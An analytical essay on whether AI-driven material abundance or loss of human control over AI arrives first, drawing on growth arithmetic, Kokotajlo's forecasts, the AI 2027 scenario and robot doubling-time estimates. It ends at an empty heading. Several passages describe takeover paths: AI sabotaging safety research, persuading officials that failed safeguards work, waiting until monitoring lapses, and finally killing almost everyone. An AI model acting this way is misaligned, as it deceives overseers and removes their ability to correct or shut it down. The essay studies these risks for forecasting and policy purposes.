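# Material abundance and loss of control over AI: which comes first, and what the order changes

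## What abundance and loss of control mean, and the three possible orders

Material abundance and loss of human control are two possible results of very advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Abundance means output so large and cheap that most people could live as well as the rich do now. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, restrain or replace the AI systems that make important decisions. Both could happen, or only one, or neither. If both happen, they may be years apart, and what governments and ordinary people can still do in the years between depends on which came first.

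Most discussion of either outcome starts from transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) describes forecasts ranging from "cornucopia" to human extinction ("p(doom)" is jargon for the probability of extinction). It notes that some forecasters, often economists, are between these extremes and think both the hopes and the fears are hugely exaggerated.

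### Abundance: how much the world makes, and who gets it

The usual measure of total output is gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. The International Monetary Fund expects it to grow by 3.1% in 2026, as ABC News reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Growth compounds, so small differences in the annual rate lead to large differences in output over time. If output grows by a fraction g each year, it doubles after n years, where (1 + g)ⁿ = 2, so n = ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

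| Growth per year | Output doubles in | Output rises tenfold in | After 15 years, output is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 23 years | 78 years | 1.6 times today's |
| 10% | about 7 years | 24 years | 4.2 times today's |
| 30% | under 3 years | 9 years | 51 times today's |

Growiec and Prettner give a reason to include the bottom row. They think growth could approach 20–30% a year once machines can do all essential work, because output could then expand about as fast as the stock of computing hardware. In their view, bottlenecks hold growth down today. A bottleneck is a task that other inputs cannot replace, so its pace limits total output. For example, if robots can build a house in a day but the permit takes six months, faster robots would barely shorten the total time.

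Two feedback loops could clear such bottlenecks. An intelligence explosion is rapid AI progress caused by AI systems improving AI systems. An industrial explosion is rapid physical growth caused by automated factories and robots building more of themselves. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, depicts both. In it, 300,000 copies of an AI that does research, each working at 60 times human speed, design their own successor. About a year later, automated zones produce a million robots a month. Most of the new manufacturing capacity in the story is used to build more of it.

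That last detail shows why GWP can mislead as a measure of abundance, because output can soar while households see little of it. The prices of essentials therefore need to be tracked separately, since they may not fall when total output rises. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI companies might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities more expensive even in a booming economy.

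The third thing to watch is median consumption, which is what the person in the middle of the distribution can buy. The World Bank publishes a related measure, the prosperity gap, which is the average factor by which people's incomes would have to rise to reach $28 a day. Our World in Data's *Prosperity gap* (2026) explains that these are international dollars, which correct for inflation and for differences in living costs. If one person has $7 a day and another has $28, the first needs 4 times their income and the second needs 1 times theirs, so the gap is the average, 2.5. If the same $35 were split evenly, the gap would fall to 1.6 with no extra output.

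Still, $28 a day is a minimum, not abundance. The World Bank described an earlier version of the standard, $25 in older prices, as close to the income of a typical person in a country just entering high-income status. Economists have not agreed on a threshold for abundance, but a reasonable one would combine the three measures: world output would grow at 10% a year or more until it reached several times today's level, essentials would take a shrinking share of an ordinary income, and the median person would consume what a well-off household in a rich country consumes now. Strictly, abundance requires only that the world *could* provide this standard of living, but median consumption shows whether people actually have it.

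There is little historical reason to assume that abundance in some countries quickly becomes abundance everywhere. Around 1800, income per head in Britain was roughly five times that in Mali (a loose estimate, since the Malian figure rests on data for West Africa as a whole). Today, adjusted for local prices, it is roughly 25 times. Mali did eventually get many of the products of the Industrial Revolution, even as the relative income gap widened. The World Inequality Database shows a similar pattern across whole regions, with a long divergence followed by partial convergence in recent years.

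A British lead of only about 0.7 percentage points a year in average growth, kept up for 225 years, was enough to open that gap. An economy growing at 30% a year would open the same gap with one growing at 3% in about seven years.

Within a country, national income is first divided into the labour share, paid to workers, and the capital share, paid to owners of assets. Kulveit and colleagues write that the American labour share has been around 60% for more than a century. Most people can buy things because somebody needs their work. If AI does that work instead, most income no longer goes to workers, and households have to live on assets they own or on what the state gives them.

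Some of the owners' income would probably be rent, which in economics means income above what is needed to keep an asset in use. If a barrel of oil costs $20 to extract, including a normal return for the investor, and sells for $70, $50 of the price is rent. The well would keep pumping without that $50, which makes rent attractive to tax and also worth fighting over.

### Loss of control, sudden and gradual

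The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey for policymakers, describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It distinguishes an active form, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from a passive form, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop exercising control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both forms in its definition. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) attributes the passive form to competitive pressure and strong trust in AI decisions.

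Loss of control can also be sudden or gradual, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) treats this difference in speed separately. In a sudden loss, an AI system might disable its monitors and copy itself to machines its developers cannot reach, within days. In a gradual loss, a bank, a hospital and a ministry might each follow an AI system's advice because it is usually better than their staff's judgment, until no one on the staff can check the advice or do the job without it. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "gradual disempowerment" for the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture, without a coup by machines.

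Whether loss of control is active or passive doesn't determine whether it is sudden or gradual. Active loss of control could be gradual, for example, if a hostile system worked towards it for years.

Sources disagree about how quickly loss of control would happen, and about whether it would happen at all. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* expects it to emerge gradually. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is more critical of the gradual accounts and points out that they all assume AI progress will continue without interruption. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never acquire the abilities this would require or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

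Definitions of loss of control differ on how much must be lost before the term applies. Chin (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, ties control to setting and achieving goals, and concludes that people can lose some of it to AI far below superhuman level. On that reading, mild loss of control has already happened. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, found that published definitions differ even on whether control can be regained. They proposed three degrees: deviations that are fairly easy to contain, a "bounded" loss that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost, and a "strict" loss that is permanent and as severe as extinction. Whether abundance or loss of control comes first matters much only where recovery is very hard or impossible.

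A company or government could use AI that it owns and fully controls to take wealth and power from everybody else. This danger is separate from loss of control, though it might feel much the same to the people who lose out. Some humans could still correct or replace the AI, and others could in principle tax, sue or overthrow its owners, whereas AI that nobody controls has no owner to put pressure on.

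### One loss, several dates

Humans may lose control over AI for good before any AI takes over. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date worth forecasting is the point of no return, when humans lose most of their ability to reduce AI risk. In one of his examples, a superhuman system is still confined to its developer's computers, but nobody knows how to make it safe, and rivals are about to build and release their own, with no time left to dissuade them. The machines might need years to take over, but the outcome is already fixed. Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord making the same point about climate change, where the damage comes long after the last chance to prevent it.

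So two people can agree on every event and still date the loss of control years apart, because they may count from when it became irreversible, when anyone noticed, or when it did harm. These points are far apart in the darker of *AI 2027*'s two endings. Humans probably have their last plausible chance of controlling their future in December 2027, when the economy is booming and politics is friendlier. Over the next two years, most diseases are cured, poverty ends, and everyone receives a luxurious basic income. People trust the AI more with every week in which nothing bad happens. Most learn that they have lost control only when the killing starts in mid-2030, if they learn it at all. The scenario is fiction, so although it shows that such a sequence is coherent, it doesn't show that it is likely.

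Loss of control may also have no single date. Kokotajlo allows that influence could gradually disappear over several years, and that this may already have begun.

### The three orders

Abundance may come first. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends but does not predict, the United States and China agree to hold back superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo about the plan, write that the economy would still roughly double every year, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, and humans could still reverse course.

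The two may also arrive together, because the same step produces both. Suppose a manufacturer hands its purchasing, hiring and investment decisions to AI. Output rises sharply, and within a few years no manager can follow the decisions well enough to overrule them. The "Take-Off" scenario in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* is close to this. It combines substantial growth, severe risks from AI systems that do not share human aims, and a race in which safety has become a lower priority.

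Loss of control could also come first, while daily life looks much as it does now. Kokotajlo imagines AI that is not yet good at much except persuasion. In his scenario, wages and prices have barely changed, but public debate has become so tribal that no government can be persuaded to take AI risk seriously, and the chance to act passes.

Which order a future belongs to depends on how the loss of control is dated. In *AI 2027*, abundance arrives after the point of no return but about a year before the killings of 2030, so it comes first only if the loss is dated by the killings. The point of no return is the better date for anyone deciding what to do, because a law or tax passed after it may change nothing. Growth and the point of no return are separate effects of AI capability, as Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, and either could come years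 before the other.

A world that misses abundance this decade can reach it in the next, but a world that loses control of AI may not get a second chance. If fast growth starts ten years late, output reaches each later level at most ten years behind schedule, though the delay harms people, such as those who die of diseases a richer world would have cured. A society can also become poorer again. About one in four developing economies was poorer at the end of 2025 than in 2019, as the Sri Lankan newspaper Daily FT reported from World Bank figures. Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible, because AI capabilities would go on growing so much faster than human ones. The contrast is weaker for a "bounded" loss of control, from which people could recover, though not without harm. It is also weaker when abundance is badly distributed, since Mali's two centuries suggest that such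 a distribution can last a very long time.

The order could therefore change what people can do about either outcome. Voters whose incomes have just doubled might resist any limit on AI, or might feel secure enough to accept one. A state's fiscal capacity, its ability to raise revenue and spend it on its aims, would grow if it could tax the new profits, but its income from taxing wages would shrink along with the labour share. It might become a rentier state, one that lives mainly on rents rather than on taxing its citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded mainly by AI profits to have little incentive to represent its people. Automation could also weaken bargaining power, meaning what a group can obtain because others lose something if it refuses to cooperate. A dockers' strike works because ships have to wait, which they would not have to do if machines unloaded them.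 All of this assumes that humans still control AI. If they have already lost control, a parliament could vote for a tax on AI profits but have no means of collecting it.

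## Why control could be lost before the economy accelerates

Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return could easily pass while world output is still growing at its usual few per cent a year. If so, growth figures would give no warning, even though an AI able to outmanoeuvre governments could presumably also run factories.

He thinks hardly anything except AI could push the world economy onto a much faster path over the next couple of decades. He considers space mining, fusion power and 3D printing unlikely to do it. Faster growth would therefore come some time after the AI capabilities that produce it. The point of no return would also follow certain AI capabilities, but these may be different ones, and the delay may be much shorter or longer.

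Whether humans lose control before growth speeds up depends on when the AI capabilities behind each change arrive and how long they then take to have their effect. Control could be lost first even if the capabilities that threaten it arrive second, provided they take effect fast enough to make up for the later start. As an invented example, suppose AI that can automate most work arrives in 2028 but needs six years of factory-building and adoption, so output takes off in 2034. If AI that can capture a government arrives in 2030 and needs only one year to do so, humans would lose control in 2031, three years before the boom.

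Kokotajlo argues that anyone who expects the two events to coincide must show both that the capabilities arrive together and that the delays are similar. That is fair, but it only establishes that the dates could be far apart. To conclude that control is likely to be lost first, we also need a reason to expect growth to take longer.

### Why taking power might need less than growth does

One reason control could be lost first is that new AI capabilities tend to appear in very expensive systems and get cheaper later. To speed up the whole world economy, AI has to do an enormous number of jobs for less than people charge. But a single very capable system that advises a political faction could be worth using even at a million dollars a day, or $365 million a year, which a large state or company could easily afford.

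Growth also takes time, because new products and robots have to be designed and tested, and factories built, before they can compete with established firms that have already paid for theirs. Politics and war can move faster. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years, though Kokotajlo concedes that many wars take longer. He also suggests that AI might learn the skills needed for politics or war more easily than those needed to run an economy, though nobody knows whether this is true.

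In Kokotajlo's most direct scenario, an AI with its own goals uses such advantages to take over the important parts of the world, politically or militarily, before growth picks up. But it may only need to neutralise its opponents, because once nobody is trying to stop it, it can wait. If a developer's safety method has failed and left the AI with the wrong goals, for example, the AI needs to convince officials that the method worked and that the people asking for more safeguards are paranoid. Plenty of respected humans would probably be arguing the same thing already. Kokotajlo was writing some years before *AI 2027*, when he could describe the opposition as a tiny group of researchers and bloggers. The opposition is larger now, and governments publish their own scenarios of AI escaping control, so neutralising it would be harder than he assumed.

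Rivalry between AI systems might not help humans keep control either. European empires kept fighting one another while they conquered other continents, and several misaligned AIs could likewise share an interest in silencing their human critics.

Humans could also lose the ability to prevent a later system from escaping, even without any scheming AI. Persuasion tools might leave public debate too tribal for governments to act, or a company that dismisses AI risk might use its own obedient AI to win the argument against its critics. Humans would remain in charge in both cases.

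In Kokotajlo's hoarding scenario, rival superpowers in something like a cold war keep most of the world's best AI research off the market, so the economy doesn't accelerate even though it could. Hoarding doesn't itself cause a loss of control, but it prevents the growth that would have shown outsiders how capable AI had become.

Kokotajlo reasons that with so many routes to losing control, at least one is fairly likely to come before growth accelerates. But the routes are not independent. Most of them need the people in charge to misjudge AI during a short, decisive period, and a government alert enough to block one would probably block several. A critic could also list just as many ways for output to accelerate first, and researchers at Epoch AI expect AI to automate ordinary work broadly before it transforms research. Kokotajlo calls his own arguments inconclusive and accepts that the point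 of no return might come just as growth picks up, or even years afterwards.

### Fast takeoff with slow growth, and the reverse

The same problem affects a common way of measuring "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed using gross world product (GWP) as a proxy. He calls takeoff slow if GWP doubles over four years (about 19% growth a year) before it first doubles in a single year. A slow takeoff is supposed to give people time to notice and respond.

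Kokotajlo would rather ask directly about the conditions that matter in the run-up to the point of no return: whether there have been smaller failures to learn from, whether many people are worried, whether AI progress is spread over many projects, whether the systems differ from one another, and whether the world is already changing in strange ways. He invents two stories in which the answers are not what you would expect from the growth figures.

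In one scenario, companies invent robots and self-driving cars years before anyone builds an AI that can escape control, but take several more years to deploy them widely. By the time the dangerous AI exists, everybody is alarmed, profits from weaker AI are huge, and there have been many warnings, so this is a slow takeoff by Kokotajlo's standard. The dangerous AI nevertheless neutralises its opponents before the robots have spread. Research then speeds up so much that world growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% without pausing at 30%, which makes the takeoff fast by Christiano's measure.

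In the other story, a government requisitions the country's big computing centres and, with a leading company, builds a human-level AI almost overnight. The AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought, or about $20 million for a working year of 2,000 hours, so it can replace hardly anyone. But it is good at predicting human behaviour, and it soon persuades the government that certain restrictions make it safe. The point of no return passes quickly and with little warning. Output then rises gradually, because the AI is expensive, computing power is scarce and the restrictions take time to overcome. World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one, so the GWP test classes this abrupt loss of control as a slow takeoff.

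The two stories show that a steady growth rate is poor evidence that there is still time to act. Both are made up, and they don't show which outcome is more likely.

### The European precedent

Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent. He uses David Roodman's reconstruction of world output, in which output in 1700 was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution conventionally begins around 1760, and growth became much faster only around 1850. Yet by 1700, he writes, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, dominated the oceans, and held ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. He thinks it was already fairly clear which part of the world would become the most powerful, and that the others could do little to change it.

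Christiano has compared a slow AI takeoff to the Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, the 150 years between 1700 and 1850 would shrink to between 18 months and 15 years.

The precedent fits the oceans and the Americas better than Asia. Even in the Americas, indigenous peoples still held much of the interior in 1700. At that time, the Dutch held only parts of the East Indies, and the Mughal, Qing and Ottoman empires governed far more people than all the European colonies together. Britain began conquering India more than fifty years later, and European states divided up most of Africa only from the 1880s, when industrial growth was well under way and supplying their steamships and guns. Some of the conquest therefore came before the acceleration, but much of it came during or after.

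The analogy also leaves out the kind of loss at issue, in which nobody controls the AI. The conquerors were people who controlled their ships and cannon, so they more closely resemble a company or state using obedient AI to dominate everyone else. Kokotajlo recognizes this problem and wonders what the historical counterpart of a misaligned AI would be. He suggests corporations that outgrow governments, or perhaps the American Revolution, in which colonies broke away from the country that had founded them, but doesn't settle on an answer.

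Cortés also had thousands of local allies and was helped by a smallpox epidemic, so his two-year conquest is weak evidence of what a technological lead can do alone. Most colonies eventually regained their independence, which makes 1700 a questionable point of no return. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the comparison. He concludes only that losing control before growth accelerates would not be wholly out of line with history, and the evidence supports that.

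### Why factories lag behind software

A better reason to expect growth to be slow is that most of what people consume is physical. Even very intelligent software can't house anyone until people or machines build the houses. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates how long the physical side of growth might take. They call it a rough research note and say they have less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions.

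They expect AI to automate physical tasks after cognitive ones, partly because the cognitive work in a field such as AI research covers a narrower range of tasks than physical work does. Documents and screen recordings also already show how people do cognitive work, whereas data on physical work is expensive to collect. Software also avoids physical problems, such as parts that jam or arrive late.

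Progress in robotics is slower too. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years to double. A developer can run millions of copies of a powerful AI as soon as training ends, but manufacturers would need years to build millions of humanoid robots, even with a perfect design.

Before the robots are ready, AI could direct human workers. A builder might wear a phone with a camera and microphone, and get advice on each step from an AI that is also coordinating everyone else on the site. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains:

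- Individual workers become about twice as productive, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average.
- Firms become about three times as productive, because the top firms are roughly that far ahead of the average.
- Physical work gets about twice as much labour, because AI has made office work pointless and those workers move over.

The product is 12, rounded to "about 10X". This is a one-time gain, since people can only work so efficiently. The estimate may also be too high. Top firms are ahead partly because they already employ top workers, so multiplying the two gains counts some of the difference twice. Some of their lead comes from better machines, which advice alone can't supply. And twice as many workers sharing the same cranes and ovens would produce less than twice as much.

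### How quickly robots could build more robots

After that, growth depends on machines that build more machines. The natural measure is the doubling time, the time the whole stock of robots, factories and tools takes to produce another stock of the same size. It equals the value of the stock divided by the value of the output it produces each year. A factory worth $1 billion that makes $500 million of new equipment a year takes two years to reproduce itself.

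Davidson and Hadshar apply this to American manufacturing, which they report as producing $2.6bn in 2022 with $5.4bn of physical capital. The units must be a slip for trillions, since $2.6 billion would be only about a hundredth of one per cent of American output that year. The slip doesn't affect the answer, because both figures are in the same unit:

$5.4 trillion ÷ $2.6 trillion a year ≈ 2.1 years

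(A summary table in the note prints the division upside down, which would give a growth rate instead of a time, but the worked examples have it the right way round.)

They then adjust this figure. Human labour makes up very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital, so the time would double to about 4.2 years if robots cost as much as the people they replaced. Automated factories could also run day and night, and tripling working hours would cut the time to 1.4 years. Davidson and Hadshar think clever AI management might cut it by a further factor of two to four, which gives an estimate of roughly a year or less.

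Their second method, to which they give less weight, is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the speed would do $240,000 worth of labour a year and cost about $100,000, so it would pay for itself in five months. New factories take a year or two to build, which raises the estimate to one to two years, but cheaper cognitive labour lowers it to about one.

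Their headline figure is thus a year, although they call "a few years" likely at the end of their appendix. The longer figure seems safer, because the manufacturing calculation assumes that every factory, including those that now make food and medicine, could switch to making capital goods. It also leaves out the machines that wear out and the mines, power stations and ports that factories depend on. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two.

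### How much abundance could arrive in the gap

Suppose humans lose control soon after AI overtakes them at cognitive work, and robots capable of all physical work come later. People could still become much richer in between. If AI-directed labour raised physical output tenfold over ten years, output would grow by about 26% a year. Even if the same increase took twenty years, growth would be about 12% a year.

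The first benefits would be uneven, however. A family might get the world's best medical advice on its phone and still be unable to afford a bigger flat. Software, legal advice, tuition and entertainment could become almost free within months, because they can be copied without factories. How soon housing, food and energy became cheaper would depend on how quickly AI could reorganise physical work, and Forethought expects regulation and people's ability to adapt to affect that.

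Robots would take longer still. At the time of the note, manufacturers had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots. To reach a billion, or about one for every eight people, the stock would have to double 13 times. At one doubling a year, that would take 13 years. But production gets cheaper with experience, and Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the stock. If the growth rate doubles after every three, and the first doubling of the stock takes a year, the world would reach a billion robots in a little under six years. If the first doubling takes two years, it would take more than eleven. These estimates don't account for shortages of materials and energy.

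Factories could also affect when a loss of control becomes visible. Davidson and Hadshar point out that many routes to an AI takeover depend on controlling new physical infrastructure. An AI whose position was already secure might therefore have reason to encourage a boom first.

### Control lost during a boom: the *AI 2027* timeline

That happens in the darker, "race" ending of *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo wrote with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. The story centers on a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose AI systems have numbered names.

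| Date | Control | Economy | What people believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2027 | OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety work; a committee votes 6–4 to keep using it | Stocks are booming and new software is everywhere | A leaked memo causes a public backlash |
| November–December 2027 | Agent-5, which Agent-4 designed to serve its own interests, starts advising political and military leaders | GDP is "ballooning" | The holidays are a time of great optimism |
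| 2028 | Officials almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations | Special economic zones produce a million robots a month by the end of the year | People who warned of disaster are the butt of jokes |
| 2029 | American and Chinese AIs merge into a successor that serves neither country | Robots and factories overfill the zones; everyone gets a generous basic income | Most think the safety problem is solved |
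| 2030 | The AI kills almost everyone | Robots have spread across large parts of the ocean | |

In the AI 2027 scenario, humans lose control of AI without any use of force. The oversight committee keeps using Agent-4 because the evidence against it is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind. Its successor, Agent-5, then wins trust through ordinary lobbying and very good advice. In December 2027 it could plausibly attempt a coup, but it waits because humans could probably still switch it off. Six months later, the system for monitoring it no longer works, and the people with formal authority over it rarely overrule it.

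The boom makes this easier. Agent-5 helps the government manage job losses so skilfully that people are happy for machines to replace them. The construction follows the stages that Davidson and Hadshar describe. Agent-5 first directs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses, and by the end of 2028 the zones could double their output in about a year even without outside trade. This match is weak evidence for those stages, because *AI 2027* refers readers to another Forethought report for the reasoning.

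In the scenario, GDP is already rising fast in December 2027, so growth doesn't strictly start after control is lost. Anyone watching GDP would have had a signal, but only a few months in advance, and most people would have taken it as good news at the time.

### How the authors have revised their dates

The year 2027 in the *AI 2027* scenario was the forecasters' single most likely year, not a firm prediction. Their median dates (the dates by which they gave even odds) were later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in January 2026, lists their medians for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. When the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, they had moved to December 2030 and January 2035, respectively.

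The forecast dates then started to move earlier again. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both medians about a year and a half earlier, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than expected. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Some of the scenario's political predictions had not come true. For example, they saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects into one national effort, which the scenario places in mid-2026.

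The largest change came on 10 November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect an AI that a company would choose over its entire human research staff to arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The group published them in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

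These dates are for capabilities, so they don't test whether loss of control or growth comes first. They are still relevant because faster AI research doesn't shorten every delay equally. If dangerous capabilities arrive three years sooner but factories take just as long to build, more of the physical boom happens after the point of no return.

Christiano's latest forecast also suggests that control could be lost first. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. A takeover that soon would leave no time for the four-year doubling of world output that defined his slow takeoff.

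## Why the economy could accelerate first, and what the data show so far

The argument that the economy could accelerate first rests on how much ordinary work there is to automate. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect AI to take over a large share of jobs across the workforce before it can do everything a scientist does. They therefore expect several disruptive waves of automation before explosive growth or very rapid scientific progress.

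Erdil and Barnett wrote about economic effects, not loss of control. But if an AI needs the full range of a researcher's skills to outmanoeuvre governments, their argument implies that people would get years of obvious warning.

### How much growth comes from research

Between 1988 and 2022, American labour productivity (output per hour of work) grew by about 1.9% a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics credits privately funded research with about 0.2 percentage points of that. Erdil and Barnett add another 0.2 points for public research, which brings research's share to roughly 20% of the growth. About half of the growth came from capital deepening, or more equipment per worker.

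Erdil and Barnett also compare how strongly output responds to labour and to research. The measure is elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when one input rises by 1%. For American labour it is about 0.6, which they think is around five times the figure for research, so the figure for research would be about 0.12. On these numbers, doubling all labour would raise output by 52% (2^0.6 ≈ 1.52), while doubling all research would raise it by 9% (2^0.12 ≈ 1.09).

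A company whose AI could do any job would probably earn more by renting it to offices, shops and factories than by reserving it for research. Research also tends to benefit firms that didn't pay for it, which makes it less attractive to investors.

But the 20% figure probably understates what research contributes. In standard growth models, firms keep adding equipment per worker only while technology keeps improving, because a machinist with nine identical lathes gains little from a tenth. Some of the growth that statisticians credit to equipment therefore depends on earlier inventions. If all of it did, research would explain about half of productivity growth. Erdil and Barnett also mention a higher estimate of about 0.3 for the research elasticity. Even at that value, doubling research would raise output by 23%, less than half the effect of doubling labour.

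### Whether AI would replace scientists late

The second part of the argument is about skills. Erdil and Barnett judged that six of 14 tasks that an official American survey lists for medical scientists need only abstract reasoning, such as writing, coding or mathematics. The six included writing grant applications and teaching. Only one of the five most important tasks qualified. The others included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples.

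An AI that could do all 14 would need to run laboratory equipment, coordinate with colleagues and keep a project on course for months. With those abilities it could also do most other jobs, and Erdil and Barnett conclude that many routine jobs would be automated first.

That works for medical research, but AI research is different. It takes place almost entirely on computers, and critics of the article have given several reasons to expect companies to automate it early:

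- AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them pays even if the AI is expensive to run.
- One brilliant idea can make up for many failed experiments, whereas a surgeon can't afford many failures.
- Few regulations require a human to do the work.
- AI companies understand this job better than any other and own detailed records of how their staff do it.

Some critics also object that economic value is the wrong measure. Automating research on chips, weapons and hacking might add little to GDP but a lot to a country's power, so governments in a race could prioritize it over consumer goods. Those priorities matter more for the order of events than how much each use of AI adds to growth, because a small, secretive research effort could produce dangerous AI without putting many people out of work.

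### Computing power as a limit

Erdil and Barnett also think an intelligence explosion would probably stall without more computers, because researchers need both good ideas and computing power for experiments.

How soon it stalls depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. When it is below 1, the scarcer input sets a ceiling. Nobody has a good estimate for AI research, so Erdil and Barnett borrow a figure of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Suppose thinking (T) and computing power (C) both start at 1 and matter equally. A standard formula for the speed of research is then:

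speed = (½T^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (0.7 − 1) ÷ 0.7 ≈ −0.43

Because ρ is negative, T^ρ shrinks towards zero as thinking grows without limit. If computing power stays at 1, the speed cannot exceed (½)^(1/ρ), which is about 5. Faster progress would require more chips, and therefore more factories, more power stations and a much larger industrial economy.

This only partly supports the economy-first view, because a fivefold speed-up would still fit five years of AI progress into one, which might be enough for an AI to escape control. Erdil and Barnett also concede that their evidence is poor and that bottlenecks could be weaker in AI research than in manufacturing.

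### How much warning a slow takeoff gives

Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. His definition came from a similar expectation. He explained in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that he thought weaker AI would already have transformed the world before anyone built a powerful general intelligence. AI Impacts, a research project, contrasts his definition with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries.

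*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raises a problem with relying on output data. AI could improve steadily for years while it accounts for a tiny part of the economy, then appear in the statistics quite suddenly. A reply to the post works through a simple case in which AI can do everything humans do and its output triples every year. The table uses that case and assumes that human output grows by 3% a year. In year 0, AI output catches up with human output, and both are set at 100.

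| Year | AI output | Human output | Total | Growth since the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 89 | 90 | 4% |
| −3 | 4 | 92 | 95 | 6% |
| −2 | 11 | 94 | 105 | 11% |
| −1 | 33 | 97 | 130 | 24% |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 53% |
| 1 | 300 | 103 | 403 | 102% |

(Rounding explains why one row doesn't quite add up.)

This is a slow takeoff, because output more than doubles between years −4 and 0 before it first doubles in a single year. But in year −3 growth is just 6%, which a government might attribute to a good recovery from a recession. Unmistakable growth starts only about two years before AI catches up. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, total output would double in a single year before it had doubled over four years, so Christiano would call the takeoff fast.

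Tom Davidson once forecast a similarly short period of visible automation. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* summarises his prediction that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Strongly superhuman AI would follow within another year. So the economy could accelerate first, and a parliament could still have little more than one term to respond.

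### What AI has added to output

By late 2026, AI had produced an investment boom but no general acceleration in growth. The economist Jason Furman estimates that Americans are spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and the computers and communications equipment in them. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection that spending will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, a larger share of the economy than in the railway or telecommunications booms.

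*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to compare today's economy with one without the AI boom. It finds that data centres alone have made GDP about 0.3% larger, which is a one-time increase rather than extra growth every year. The effect is small because most of the equipment is imported. Spending is above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that goes to imports, which add nothing to American output. Including the stock market boom, which makes shareholders feel richer and spend more, raises the gain to about 0.6%.

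Neither figure measures useful work by AI. Building the data centres would have raised GDP even if they had then stood idle. Furman left productivity out of the calculation and calls the signs that it has improved "debatable and not large".

His figures also show no sign of an industrial explosion. A surge in robot factories would require more factory construction, but spending on it fell by 22% over the past year, after adjusting for costs. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has slipped from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

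Economists disagree about whether AI has begun to raise productivity. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) attribute the recent rise in productivity mostly to causes that predate generative AI. The economist Alex Imas was more optimistic in the March update of *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, interpreting a large upward revision of the official data as a sign of gains from AI. Both views allow for a bigger effect later.

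### Who uses AI, and what has happened to jobs

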